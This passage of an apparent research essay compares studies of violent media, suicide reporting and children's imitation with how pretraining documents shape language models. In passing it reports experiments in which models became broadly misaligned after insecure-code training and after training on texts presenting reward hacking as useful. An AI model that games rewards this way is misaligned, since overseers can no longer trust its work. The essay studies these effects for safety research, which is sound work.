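- Only 4% of violent programs emphasized an anti-violence theme.

The researchers classed the film *South Central* as anti-violent because of its educational context, although it depicts many violent acts. A developer makes the same judgment when keeping a web page that discusses abuse but rewriting one that is itself abusive. However, this part of the study analyzed only the programs, not how children reacted to them. The researchers relied on a review of earlier research to decide which portrayals were risky.

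A 1998 report on children's television, covered by Education Week (1998), described violence as riskiest when an attractive character commits it, it seems justified, nobody punishes it, and the victim hardly suffers. Broadcasters questioned the findings, noting that another study had found that most graphic violence was on cable channels.

Experiments give some support to the concern about justification. *Media Exposure's Impact on Latitude of Moral Sanction for Violent Reprisal* (Lachlan, 2003) cites three in which violence that seemed justified made aggression more likely, and one suggesting that unjustified violence may reduce it. The insecure-code experiments seem to show the opposite, since a legitimate reason for the code kept GPT-4o from becoming broadly misaligned. However, a film that justifies a beating still shows someone getting hurt and presents that as acceptable, whereas a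 teacher who asks for flawed code to show a class isn't hurting anyone.

The documents that presented reward hacking as useful are more like the film, because they portrayed conduct that is normally wrong as acceptable. Models trained on them seem to have become more misaligned after learning to cheat. A rewriter explaining why a mob attacked someone therefore has to avoid making the attack sound deserved.

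Violent programs may also affect what viewers expect of other people. *A Review of Research on the Impact of Violence in Entertainment Media* (US Federal Trade Commission, 2000) describes work by George Gerbner and his associates on this "mean world" effect. People who watched more than three hours of television a day were more likely to see the world as dangerous than people who watched two hours or less, though later studies gave mixed support. The model that had read about exploitative chatbot users became similarly suspicious.

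At least one finding about context probably doesn't carry over to models. According to UCSB, advisories and age ratings made programs more attractive to boys, especially those aged 10 to 14. A boy may choose a film because adults have told him not to watch it, but a model doesn't choose its pretraining documents. A label can still trigger bad behavior later, because the model has learned what kind of text follows it.

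### How large is the effect?

Psychologists still argue about how much violent media affect children outside the laboratory. Reviews usually report a correlation between exposure and aggression, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If half of all children play violent games and half of all children count as aggressive, a correlation of 0.08 means that 54% of the players are aggressive, compared with 46% of the other children. At 0.3, the figures would be 65% and 35%.

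*Influence of Media Violence on Youth*, a 2003 review, argues for a substantial effect. It puts the size of the effect between 0.13 and 0.32 and describes the findings as consistent across methods, populations and kinds of media. Dartmouth's *Children's Violent Video Game Play Associated with Increased Physical Aggressive Behavior* (2018) reports an analysis of 24 studies that followed over 17,000 young people over time. Playing violent games was associated with later increases in physical aggression, but the correlation was only about 0.08.

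Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, combined 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found a correlation of 0.059 between aggressive game play and later aggression. They also gave each study up to six points for good practices, such as using a standard measure of aggression or publishing the analysis plan in advance. In the studies with more of these practices, the correlation was 0.012, too small to distinguish from zero. Effects were also slightly smaller in longer studies, though one would expect them to be larger if small effects built up over the years.

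Researchers' expectations may have influenced some results. Drummond and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.114 in papers that cited no research contradicting their hypothesis, and 0.032 in papers that cited at least some. This is a reason to give more weight to studies that fix their methods in advance, though it doesn't prove that expectations caused the difference. *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (2019), which fixed its methods in advance, found no link.

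Other recent work supports a real effect. *The effect of media violence on aggression* (Kim, 2024) reviewed 109 articles from 2015 to 2022, covering 107,803 participants, and found that exposure to violent media was associated with more aggressive feelings, thoughts and behavior in every demographic group. Kim also estimated that 63% of the findings would replicate, which is better than average for social psychology. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* (2025) found that boys whose parents reported more violent viewing in preschool described themselves as more aggressive 11 years later. *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects* disputes a 2024 study that found no significant effect of violent games.

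Researchers who study violent video games disagree more about whether the effect on children matters than about its size. The Association for Psychological Science's *More Common Ground Than Conflict in Video Game Data* reports that Mathur and VanderWeele compared the rival analyses in 2019 and concluded that they consistently show a small harmful effect. Drummond and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any effect below 0.1 as too small to be meaningful, while other researchers think a small effect on millions of children is worth worrying about.

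Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since aggressive children may prefer violent programs. Experiments avoid this problem but have others. The Federal Trade Commission's review cites the psychologist Jonathan Freedman's objection that children tend to do what they think a researcher wants. A child who watches an adult hit a doll and then finds a similar doll may think they are supposed to hit it.

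The same review describes a study of a Canadian town that got television later than its neighbors. Over two years, its children became more aggressive in the playground, while children in two comparison towns did not. The arrival of television may have mattered more than how much violence it showed. One comparison town received only the public channel and the other also received more violent American channels, but their children were about equally aggressive.

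Whichever side is right, children are a poor guide to how strongly text affects a model. Children watch a lot of violence, and according to estimates for video games, most behave much as they would have otherwise. But in Tice and colleagues' experiment, a small share of documents about well-behaved AI greatly changed a model's choices. One likely reason is that children also learn from parents, friends and what happens when they hit someone, while a model in pretraining learns only from text.

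### When the lesson doesn't get through

An audience can miss a program's moral. Wilson (2008), in *Media and children's aggression, fear and altruism (Part 1)*, describes an experiment with a family sitcom in which a young character was either afraid of earthquakes or angry after falling off a bicycle. Half the children saw only this plot, and half saw it with a humorous subplot. The subplot made the emotional event harder to understand for children from kindergarten to second grade, but not for older children. This fits other findings that young children have difficulty connecting scenes separated in time.

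A program about friendship could go wrong in the same way if it shows ten minutes of quarreling and then one minute of apology. A preschooler who doesn't connect the two might learn some new insults and miss the reason for the apology. The subplot didn't affect the older children's understanding, but children of all ages who saw it took the character's distress less seriously, and those who saw the earthquake episode with the subplot judged real earthquakes to be less severe.

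A model can lose a frame too, for example when a document is cut between the warning and the quotation. But a model can also fail after recognizing the frame. The models in Slocum and colleagues' experiment recognized the notices about false documents and still came to treat the more plausible claims as true, whereas the child in the sitcom experiment missed the connection. Making the frame clearer might therefore help the child more than the model.

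There is some evidence that older children can learn lessons from the programs they watch. Wilson describes studies by Sandra Calvert and Jennifer Kotler, who asked children in second to sixth grade what they had learned from particular episodes. With educational programs, the children reported lessons about feelings and getting along with others more often than facts about science or history. But the researchers didn't check whether the children behaved any differently. What the children said may not predict what they do, just as a model's stated opinion of scams may not predict what it does.

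### Tone and method in reports of suicide

News reports about suicide can be dangerous in both their tone and their details. The World Health Organization's guidance for journalists treats these as separate problems. It advises against language that sensationalizes suicide or presents it as a solution, and against describing the method.

Media coverage of suicide may do harm or good. Researchers call a rise in suicides after prominent or sensational coverage the Werther effect, and a protective effect of stories about people who get through a crisis the Papageno effect. There is more evidence for the Werther effect, but much of it compares news coverage with the number of deaths that followed, which makes it hard to separate the effect of tone from that of details about the method or the amount of coverage.

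For someone who rewrites training data, the guidance is a more useful model than the classroom because it doesn't assume that a good explanation makes every detail safe. Someone following it would check each rewrite twice, once for its attitude to suicide and once for what it reveals about methods. The protective effect also suggests that a rewrite can do more than tone down the original, for instance by describing how someone found help. However, the guidance is about how a text affects vulnerable people who read it, whereas training data affects people only through what the model later writes.

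### Where a model differs from a child

The children in the 1961 experiment had no chance to hit the doll while they watched, so they learned without practicing. A model in ordinary pretraining can't watch without practicing, because it practices predicting every word it reads. Masked SLUNG is closer to watching, because it leaves the harmful words out of that practice. So the research on children fits masking better than reframing, at least when the rewritten page still quotes the harmful words.

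Despite this difference, Bandura's distinction between learning an act and performing it still partly applies to models. A model can have a capability it seldom uses, and it may learn how to do something from text that condemns it. But a child may hold back from something already learned, whereas in pretraining the same weight updates teach a model both what to write and how likely it should be to write it.

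Punishment also affects children and base models differently. A child who sees an attacker get a spanking can expect the same treatment, and that expectation affects what the child does next. Cigales (1995), in *Vicarious Reinforcement Is a Result of Earlier Learning*, argues that children copy behavior they have seen rewarded because of what they learned earlier. If so, seeing someone else punished may also deter only children with relevant experience. A base model has never received a punishment that it could expect again. It can learn from stories that fraudsters often go to prison, but next-token prediction gives it no incentive to avoid prison.

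Post-training may supply part of what is missing. Bandura writes that people also hold back from actions they disapprove of, even when nobody else would punish them. An assistant with a stable character might reject a scam for a similar reason, and pretraining on moral explanations might make such a character easier to build. But nobody has shown that the explanations work by giving the model standards of its own. The results could also have a simpler cause, such as the model becoming less likely to produce a hostile voice.

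The order of the text should matter more for a model than for a child. In the 1965 experiment, the punishment came after the attack and still reduced imitation. Since a model predicts each word only from the words before it, we expect a punishment at the end of a text to do less to reduce imitation by a model than an explanation at the beginning.

Researchers could test this by repeating the 1965 experiment with language models. They would write three sets of stories around the same scam messages, with the fraudster getting rich, going to prison, or facing no consequences. A fourth set would mention the prison term before the message instead of after it. After training one model on each set, they would count how often each writes a scam unprompted. They would then give all the models the same brief, harmless training in following instructions and ask them directly for a scam. If models learn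 as the children did, mentioning prison at the end would reduce unprompted scams but not the quality of the scams they write on request. If the order of the text matters as much as the training formula suggests, mentioning prison would help mainly when it comes before the message.
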